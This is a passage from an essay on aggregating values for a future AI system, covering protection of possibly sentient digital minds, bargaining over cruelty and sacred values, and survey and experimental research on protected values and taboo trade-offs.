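One solution is to extend Cederborg's rule to created minds, giving them control over preferences about their own treatment but no vote on other matters. Creating more of them would bring their owner no extra votes. In practice this would resemble a minimum standard, except that each mind's own volition would determine what counted as mistreatment. This suits minds very unlike ours, but the protection fails when the creator has chosen what the mind will accept.

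Moret does not claim that designers should definitely try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge how much they suffered. A programming error could reverse the goal and make the AI maximize what sentient beings least want. Opponents might also react so strongly that non-humans ended up worse off.

### Paying the others to stop

People who care about the victims could instead buy them better treatment. Suppose the majority holds 95 units of resources and the minority holds 5, and every unit is worth the same to the majority. If treating the victims humanely reduces the value the majority gets from its resources by 1%, the minority can compensate it with 0.95 units. If the majority enjoys the cruelty so much that stopping would reduce that value by 20%, it would need 19 units in compensation, which is more than the minority has.

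| Share of its value the majority would lose | Lowest price | Minority's remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| 3% | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 19 | No deal |

The minority can't offer the majority enough to end the practice if the practice is worth more than about 5.3% of the majority's value. If the majority required 19 units to end it, the minority's 5 units could rescue at most about a quarter of the victims, provided the majority would accept a trade for only some of them.

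Even an affordable deal may cost much more than the lowest price. Let V be the number of units that the minority would consider a fair exchange for ending the cruelty. When the majority's loss is 0.95 units, the Nash solution sets the payment at

(V + 0.95)/2,

up to the 5 units the minority owns. If V is 3, it pays 1.98. If V is 9.05 or more, it hands over everything, although humane treatment still costs the majority less than one unit.

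The compensation needed to stop cruelty also depends on how many people enjoy it. Suppose the owners of 90 units would lose 1% of their value by stopping, and the owners of the other 5 would lose 20%. The minimum compensation is then 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 units, which the minority can provide. Since unprovoked spite seems rare, this is more realistic than a whole majority that would lose 20%. Forethought likewise expects that a minority could trade for much better treatment of digital beings if most people merely care little about them.

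These terms would change if the majority already had almost everything it could use. It might then spend an extra 1% of its resources on humane treatment for almost nothing in return. But if it enjoyed the cruelty itself, extra resources might not make up for losing that enjoyment.

### Should anyone have to pay?

Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable for people who care about animals to use some of their influence to protect them. He argues that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to these people rather than to people who don't care. This treats animal protection as something they want for themselves, as others might want an opera house. But if animals have claims of their own, the people who care are using their influence to meet other people's obligations. Few would say that a woman who hears her neighbour beating his son should have to pay to keep the boy safe.

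Payment also moves resources from people who care to those willing to be cruel, so kinder values shape less of the future. Shulman and Bostrom raise the related objection that weighting preferences by bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable, however little power the vulnerable have.

Paying to end cruelty can also encourage more of it. One of Forethought's examples of moral trade is buying a caged bird to set it free. This is good for that bird, but the seller may use the money to catch another. The problem is worse with digital minds, because an owner could practice extortion by copying a suffering mind a million times and charging for each release.

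Buyers could reduce this risk by paying once for a permanent ban across a whole domain and refusing to pay for individual victims. Even so, payment seems a poor way to prevent severe suffering. It is better suited to improvements above a minimum standard, such as giving well-treated animals more space.

### Which systems can suffer?

A minimum standard can't protect the simulated peasants unless someone can tell whether they feel anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that we can't yet tell whether a given AI system is conscious. Features such as memory or a model of itself can only make consciousness more or less likely.

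*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 views of consciousness with 206 such indicators. Experts assessed whether each system had these indicators, and the researchers weighted each view by how plausible other experts found it. The evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, though not decisively, and far more strongly against it in ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot. It strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and the results do not cover the more capable systems of 2026.

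Writers disagree about whether current AI systems are conscious. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that nobody can reasonably dismiss the possibility that leading systems are. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, denies that they feel or suffer, and warns that systems trained to think they might have rights could be impossible to control. He quotes the AI company Anthropic, which says it is unsure whether its model Claude has interests that matter morally. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, do not rule out artificial consciousness, but think that current neural networks are unlikely to have it and that granting them personhood would be disastrous.

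According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living systems and does not come from computation. If he is right, the simulated peasants feel nothing, but wild animals on other planets still could.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median answers were:

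| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some AI system already has experiences | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that we could tell | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence needed before giving a system some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

The figure in the last row is far above the non-negligible chance that Moret considers sufficient. He would include a system with a 10% chance of being sentient, while most respondents would probably give it no consideration. Support for protecting sentient AI systems was also much lower than for animals, and closer to that for businesses.

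A delay could affect enormous numbers of minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The experts expected that within five years of the first one, such systems would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. They disagreed about whether that welfare would be good or bad overall, and expected the public to underestimate it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who already took the subject seriously.

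A standard could allow for this uncertainty by requiring more protection as the evidence grows. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes such a scheme, grouping indicators into five areas relevant to welfare and linking them to specific duties. An owner might only have to avoid training methods that could cause severe distress when the probability is low, but might have to stop when it is higher.

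The worries about control are a stronger objection to giving AI systems delegates than to forbidding people to make those systems suffer. A vote would give a system power over others, and if the system turned out to feel nothing, its votes would displace those of beings that do. A mistaken ban on a simulation would stop the historian's research, but it would not give the simulated peasants power over anyone.

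### Inspection and privacy

Someone also has to find out what happens inside each domain. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern any computer that can house digital minds, including privately owned ones. An owner could imprison, copy or torment a mind without anyone outside noticing, so they suggest an equivalent of the services that protect children from abuse. The rules might have to cover an AI system's private thoughts too, because a sufficiently capable system could create conscious beings in its own mind and mistreat them. Bostrom and Shulman call this "mind crime".

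Such powers could destroy privacy. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then forgets what it saw. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it works. The inspector would be more thorough than Roko's proposal for separate utopias, which would reveal only the results of specified tests, but it would still keep an owner's innocent secrets from the other parties.

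The inspections would have to be frequent. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could experience nearly three years of abuse in one day between inspections. Continuous monitoring would close that gap, but owners might still hide minds with encryption.

Parties that distrust each other also need to trust the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that enforce treaties. Rivals could build such a system together, but the more skilled party might hide a flaw in it. Or the less skilled party could build it and the more skilled party could check it, if the less skilled party is able to build one that works.

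The parties would also have to limit what the inspector may report. If a majority could add to the list of crimes, it might tell the inspector to look for heresy as well as torture. Requiring unanimity would have the same drawback as it does for the common law between domains. It would be safer to fix severe suffering as the only crime the inspector may report. The inspector could still apply new evidence about which minds can suffer, but it could not enforce anyone's other preferences.

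## Are sacred values truly non-negotiable?

A designer who bans severe suffering before the delegates meet has made one matter non-negotiable. Many people treat some of their own values the same way, like a widow who won't sell her ring or a believer who won't give up a holy site. If the bargaining rules treat every such refusal as a fixed limit, two people with conflicting sacred values can block any agreement between them. But rules that make every sacred value tradeable may misrepresent what these people care about.

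### Goods that a price can spoil

Refusing to sell some things is part of valuing them. Suppose a man would drop his oldest friend for $50,000. Most people would say he isn't much of a friend, even if he enjoys her company and nobody ever makes him the offer. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) use the term "constitutive incommensurability" for cases like this, in which comparing two values undermines one of them. They summarize the idea as "To compare is to destroy" and credit it to the philosopher Joseph Raz.

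People often find it offensive even to compare a sacred value with money. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give the example of asking parents how much money their children are worth. Tetlock and colleagues explain that a trade becomes taboo when someone applies market rules to a relationship that runs on different rules. Families share the care of children without keeping accounts, and democracies give each citizen one vote. If people could sell their votes, buyers and sellers might both be satisfied, but citizens would no longer have an equal say.

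*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) quotes a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She objected that such analysis ignores the possibility that people value endangered species as unique and irreplaceable, and therefore accept norms against trading them for lesser goods. The same objection applies to a delegate that measures everything its client cares about on one scale.

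This is a good argument against certain kinds of exchange, but it doesn't show that sacred goods outweigh everything else. A father who takes a better-paid job in another city will see less of his daughter. He has given up time with her for money, but nobody would say he has sold her. When someone says that a thing is not for sale at any price, they might mean one of three things:

- Absolute priority. Any loss of this good, or any risk to it, outweighs any gain in ordinary goods.
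- A very high price. Some gain would be enough, though nobody is likely to offer it.
- A refusal of certain payments. Money is the wrong kind of thing to accept for it, but another sacred good, an apology or a matching sacrifice might be acceptable.

If the widow gave her ring absolute priority, she would never wear it outdoors, because she might lose it. If she put a very high price on it, she would sell it to a rich enough buyer. If she refused only certain kinds of payment, she would turn that buyer down but might give the ring to her granddaughter.

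### Why absolute priority has no utility function

Absolute priority breaks the continuity condition in Nash's theory, as the widow's case showed earlier. To see this in numbers, suppose losing the ring would cost her U units of utility and the best ordinary gain on offer is worth 1. She should accept a probability p of losing the ring in return for that gain whenever

p × U < 1.

She would refuse every risk only if U were at least 1/p for every p above zero, and no finite number is that large.

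The difficulty can arise even without gambles, if the sacred good comes in degrees. Imagine a conservationist who ranks outcomes by how much of a forest survives, and uses money only to break ties. Economists call this ranking lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. For each possible area of forest, she prefers that area plus $100 to that area alone, so a utility function must give the first a higher number, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different areas can't overlap, because she prefers a larger area to a smaller one regardless of the money. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible areas. But the possible areas are like the points on a line, which can't be listed one after another, while the fractions can. There are therefore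 too few fractions for such a utility function to exist.

The conservationist would also spend everything she had to save the last square metre of forest. Baron and Leshner point out that people can't do this for the environment, human life and human rights all at once. They add that if a government surveys people about what public goods are worth, one person who claims that a forest has infinite value makes the average infinite, so that person alone decides the outcome. If two people make such claims about conflicting goods, the survey can't support any decision.

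### One site and 100 units of money

A bargain copes better than a survey average. Suppose A and B are dividing a site and 100 units of money, and both get zero if they don't agree. A values the site at 10 and B values it at M, which is more than 10. If B gets the site and A gets x of the money, the Nash product is

x × (M + 100 − x),

which is largest at x = (M + 100)/2, up to the 100 units available.

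| B's value for the site (M) | A's money | B's money | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Once M reaches 100, B hands over all the money and has nothing left to offer, so a higher M makes no difference. B would accept the same deal if the site had absolute priority. The delegates can therefore often settle a case like this without knowing whether a value is infinite or just very large.

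In the earlier example, a stronger objection to how A lived increased B's share of the resources. Here, a stronger attachment to the site costs B money, because B has something else that A wants. This is hard on B, since A hardly cares about the site. A might even claim it only because B holds it sacred, like the farmer who bought hens because a rich vegan lived next door.

How much a party would give up to remove a small risk shows whether it values something highly or gives it absolute priority. Suppose B has the site, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that a flood will destroy it, and can give up some or all of its 100 units to remove the risk. If B values the site at 1,000 units, it would give up at most 0.01 units. If the site has absolute priority, B would give up all 100 if necessary.

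Suppose both parties consider the site sacred and value it at 1,000. If one gets the site and the other gets all the money, the product is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. If they toss a coin for the site and split the money, each expects 550 and the product is 302,500, so the Nash solution is the coin toss. Two parties who give the site absolute priority could accept this too, because each prefers an even chance of getting the site to neither of them getting it.

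The coin toss stops working if one of them already owns the site and keeps it when talks fail, because the owner would then be risking a sacred good and getting nothing in return. It also fails if either thinks gambling over a holy place is sacrilege. They could instead use the site in alternate weeks, which gives each the same expected value without the gamble, provided half the time is worth half as much. A pilgrim might accept that, but it would not help someone whose faith forbids other people's rites there.

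### How people react to taboo trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues studied reactions to such trades among student activists recruited between 1991 and 1994. The students judged routine purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, human organs, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68.

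The taboo trades hardly bothered libertarians, while socialists objected even to some routine purchases. Students who felt more outrage were also more likely to want the trades banned. A man who won't sell his own kidney has a sacred value about his own life, but if he wants nobody else to sell one either, he also has an external preference.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, Robert could save Johnny or spend $1 million on other hospital needs. In the other, he could save Johnny or another sick boy. The researchers also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The table shows how much outrage participants felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

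| Robert's alternatives | His decision | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million | Spends the money on the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny or $1 million | Saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny or another boy | Saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Participants thought better of Robert for taking his time when he was choosing between two lives, but worse of him for hesitating when he was choosing between Johnny's life and money, even if he went on to save Johnny. An AI that works out what each delegate would accept has to consider every such trade, which is what these participants condemned. It's unclear whether they would mind as much if a machine considered the trades on their behalf.

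Their reaction also depended on how the trade was described. The $1 million would have paid for better equipment and better doctors, which might have saved other children. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred goods. If the new description is more accurate, accepting the trade is a reasonable response to it. But if the money would mostly have raised salaries, talk of other children's lives would be manipulation. Idealization should therefore give people the fullest description of a trade, even when another description would make agreement easier.

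### Do protected values give way?

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values are absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. Several findings that Baron and Leshner review fit this theory. People who treat forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. And they are less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several.

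That last finding is evidence against the idea that these people give forests absolute priority, which would lead them to save as many as possible. They object to the act of destroying forests. This is a problem for delegates, who compare outcomes. A conservationist might refuse to sign away one forest to save ten, but accept the same result more easily if an arbitrator imposed it. Whether her delegate can agree to the deal may depend on whether she regards the delegate's signature as her own act.

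Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see how firmly people hold such values. In the first, 50 students considered 13 actions. On average, 57% called an action unacceptable however great the benefits. The share ranged from 28% for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. When the interviewer asked the students to look for exceptions, they found one for about half of the values they had protected, but they changed only 10% of those answers.

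A later experiment with 63 people produced a larger effect. Some participants tried to think of exceptions for half of the items. The share of those items they protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share of other items they protected barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Most of the exceptions people found to protected values involved more of the same good, such as killing some members of a species to save others, or trading lives for lives. In nearly half of the cases where people thought of an exception to a protected value, they continued to protect it.

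Another experiment set protected values against each other. Participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or enforcement of civil rights laws. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they did not call either cut morally wrong. But in 23% of these conflicts they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for ordinary values. The delegates couldn't rely on avoiding such choices in a bargain over the whole future.

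People also tolerated small risks to protected values. In one experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | No protected value at stake | Protected value at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
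| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

In the last experiment, the amount of harm mattered too, although people with protected values often say that it doesn't. People also accepted harm to protected values more often when they rated particular risks first (36% of cases) than when they stated their values first (18%).

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results suggest that few people give these values absolute priority. Accepting a small risk is inconsistent with absolute priority, unless people treat a one-in-ten-million chance as zero. Baron and Leshner add that a policy of accepting risks eventually produces losses. If a government repeatedly accepts a one-in-ten chance that a species will go extinct, some species will almost certainly die out, so anyone who approves of the policy has in effect accepted some extinctions.

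But someone who accepts a small risk of losing a thing may still refuse to sell it. Suppose the widow wears her ring to a party for a pleasure worth $1 to her, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing it. Dividing the $1 by that chance gives the ring a price of $1 million, yet she might turn down $1 million for it. Baron and Leshner suggest using small risks or amounts to measure protected values this way, an idea they credit to the economist Thomas Schelling, but they leave open whether people would accept the results. Similarly, a town that builds a road knows that somebody will eventually die on it, but it would not hand over a resident to be killed in exchange for a free road.

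### Money and apologies in real conflicts

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with more at stake than students answering questions about dolphins: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They classed respondents as moral absolutists on an issue if those respondents rejected any trade over it "no matter how great the benefit" to their people. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54% of the students about Jerusalem and the right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

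The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with the settlers, the versions were:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- The same deal, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The same deal, but the Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

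The last version gave the settlers almost nothing material, since the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

Non-absolutists opposed the deal less when it brought extra benefits, but absolutists reacted with more anger and more support for violence against it. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters and the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students by about half. The sacrifice did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they don't seem to have taken it as a sign that the other side would keep its word.

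These results are much better explained by the settlers refusing certain kinds of payment than by their having a very high price. If they were holding out for more money, an offer of $100 billion should have reduced their opposition at least slightly. The results also fit poorly with the idea that keeping the land had absolute priority, because a concession that protected no land made giving up land less objectionable. Ginges and colleagues say that resisting a buyout doesn't make a value infinite.

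Interviews with leaders support the same conclusion. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that if Israel apologized for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, negotiations over the right of return could follow. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Both sought verbal concessions, though ones with political consequences. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which also draws on surveys and interviews from this conflict, argues that reframing such issues can help break a deadlock.

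Some leaders offered no such opening. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) quotes a 2009 interview in which Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, said he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel. And people who react with less anger to a hypothetical deal may still reject a real one.

Researchers have found a similar effect in Iran. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), a small study, found that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred, but it did not distinguish nuclear energy from weapons. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 Iranians about energy and another 579 about weapons. About one in seven people in each group held the programme they were asked about sacred. All participants considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel gave up their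 programmes. Some also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused.

Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, the payment and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers analysed them together. In the combined data, they lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger people expected among Iranians. The fall in approval was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. The weapons experiment showed no such effect, but it included just 75 people who held the programme sacred. A direct comparison didn't establish that the effects differed between the two programmes. The participants were online volunteers, mostly male and highly educated, and many lived abroad.

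If the effect of threats is real, it matters for extortion. In the site example, B's attachment let A take all the money. A party that becomes less willing to deal when threatened is a poor target, though it may also lose agreements that would have suited it.

Several researchers worked on both the Israeli-Palestinian and the Iranian studies, so replication by an unconnected group would strengthen the case. *What Sustains Wars* still concludes that buying off committed fighters could backfire and that businesslike negotiation would probably fail, though it allows that struggles for power may also involve a good deal of ordinary calculation. Some people are uncomfortable with deals over principle even in calmer settings, since treating beliefs as commodities was the second most common worry among Pelc's respondents.

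### Values people would not sell for $100

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 adults choose one statement from each of 62 pairs. The pairs ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and its opposite to statements about God and about killing an innocent person. Participants could then offer each answer for sale for real money, at a price between $1 and $100, or keep it out of the sale. If a randomly drawn amount exceeded their price, they received that amount and had to sign the opposite statement. The researchers treated the answers people kept out of the sale as sacred.

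On average, people put 59% of their answers up for sale, more than they had earlier said they would. When asked again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96% of the values they had refused to sell. They also said they had based their choice on right and wrong for 73% of these values, compared with 28% of the values they had offered for sale.

Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the sale. The ones they later refused to sell produced more activity in two regions that earlier research linked to moral judgement and to recalling rules. The ones they offered for sale produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex, which earlier research linked to weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues concluded that people store sacred values as rules.

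This doesn't rule out a very high price. Someone whose price is $10 million has no reason to work out costs and benefits when the limit is $100, and a rule against selling would save effort. The real stakes were even lower. Each person's final payment was an average over all 62 items, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have changed little, because fewer people named prices close to $100. But that is weak evidence about an offer thousands of times larger. Signing a statement also doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

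*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019) studied supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda, who rated their willingness to fight and die at 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for other values. Sacred values produced less activity in areas including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with deliberately weighing costs and benefits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a review of research on status and identity, warns that studies like this chose people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to other people.

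A delegate has to represent how a person would want to decide after considering the alternatives. Brain scans can't show this, even if they show how the person reaches a decision today.

### What reflection might change

Baron and Leshner describe values as judgements that people endorse on reflection, and say people may want public policy to follow those judgements even when their own behaviour doesn't. On this view, a conservationist who feels guilty about buying products that harm forests may still sincerely hold forests sacred, and her guilt is a sign that she does. Her delegate should therefore not infer a price for forests from what she buys.

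They also suspect that many protected values are hasty generalizations. Someone may agree that nothing could justify destroying a rainforest because they haven't thought of a benefit such as a cure for malaria. If asking people for one exception can remove more than a quarter of their protected values, much longer reflection might remove many more. But the experimenters asked only for reasons to give way. A delegate would also have to consider reasons to hold firm, such as what happens to friendships or votes once people can buy them, and might then come to treat some tradeable values as sacred.

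Some people's reasons for refusing to trade depend on the limits of human judgment. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, participants could say why they found an action unacceptable. In 28% of answers, they said it was wrong as a general rule but that there should be exceptions "if we are sure enough". In 9%, they said that good exceptions exist but people can't recognize them. Both reasons would lose much of their force for a well-informed delegate, who could recognize the exceptions. In 38% of answers, however, participants couldn't imagine any acceptable case.

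In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron argues that protected values are often moralistic, meaning that people try to impose a goal on others regardless of their true interests. He thinks that such goals often come with false beliefs, and that reflection can weaken them. If so, idealization would reduce meddling as well as deadlock. It would have less effect on a settler who knows what the land would fetch and objects to selling it because his ancestors are buried there.

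Stability over several months is weak evidence either way. It shows that people weren't answering at random, but a prejudice can be just as stable as a considered conviction.

### Testing a claim of sacredness

Ordinary negotiators expect each other to exaggerate, and may call an issue non-negotiable as a tactic. Idealized delegates would represent their clients accurately, so bluffing would be less of a problem. They would still need to know what a client's refusal means, and checking a few questions against the client's extrapolated volition could help.

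| Question | Absolute priority | Very high price | Refusal of certain payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept a tiny risk to it for an ordinary gain? | No | Yes | Often |
| Would you give it up for enough money? | No | Yes | No |
| Would you give up one such thing to save two? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule |
| Could an apology or a matching sacrifice make a concession acceptable? | No | Only if it is worth enough | Possibly |

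Baron and Leshner suggest also asking how bad the loss would be if natural events had caused it. If a believer would mourn a holy site just as much after an earthquake destroyed it, he cares about the outcome. If he would mind much less, he mainly objects to someone giving it up.

Another test is to change what happens if talks fail. Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations*, found that sacred issues had no effect on the results when negotiators thought they had weak alternatives to a deal. They suggest calling the issues "pseudo-sacred" in such cases. This test can be unfair to the poor. A widow who sells her ring to feed her children has shown that she values them more than the ring, but she may have been sincere when she said she would never sell it for a profit. The fallback if talks fail should leave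 both sides well enough off that neither has to give up a sacred value out of desperation.

A designer should also avoid rewarding people for making more things sacred. If a party can get a site without giving anything up by calling it sacred, people have a reason to cultivate such attachments before the AI extrapolates their values, just as they might drop their concern for shared goods to avoid contributing to them. Requiring a concession in return for the site, as the Nash solution does, removes that incentive. But a payment doesn't show how much someone values the site if they have more money than they can use, because they give up nothing they value.

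If the trouble is that money is the wrong kind of payment, the delegates could negotiate over sacred goods separately. But this can leave both sides much worse off. In the site example, suppose A values the site at 10 and B at 1,000. In a single negotiation, B buys the site, which leaves A with 100 and B with 1,000. If the talks are separate and both sides get nothing from any that fail, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for the site and split the money equally, which gives A an expected 55 and B 550. If both value the site at 1,000, each expects 550 whether or not the talks are separate.

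It therefore makes sense to keep money out of a dispute when both sides hold the same thing sacred, and to allow payment when only one does, unless that side thinks even buying a holy place is wrong. Separate talks would also leave room for the apologies and matching sacrifices that softened opposition in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians. The loser of the coin toss might find the result easier to accept if the winner publicly acknowledged that the site was sacred to both of them.
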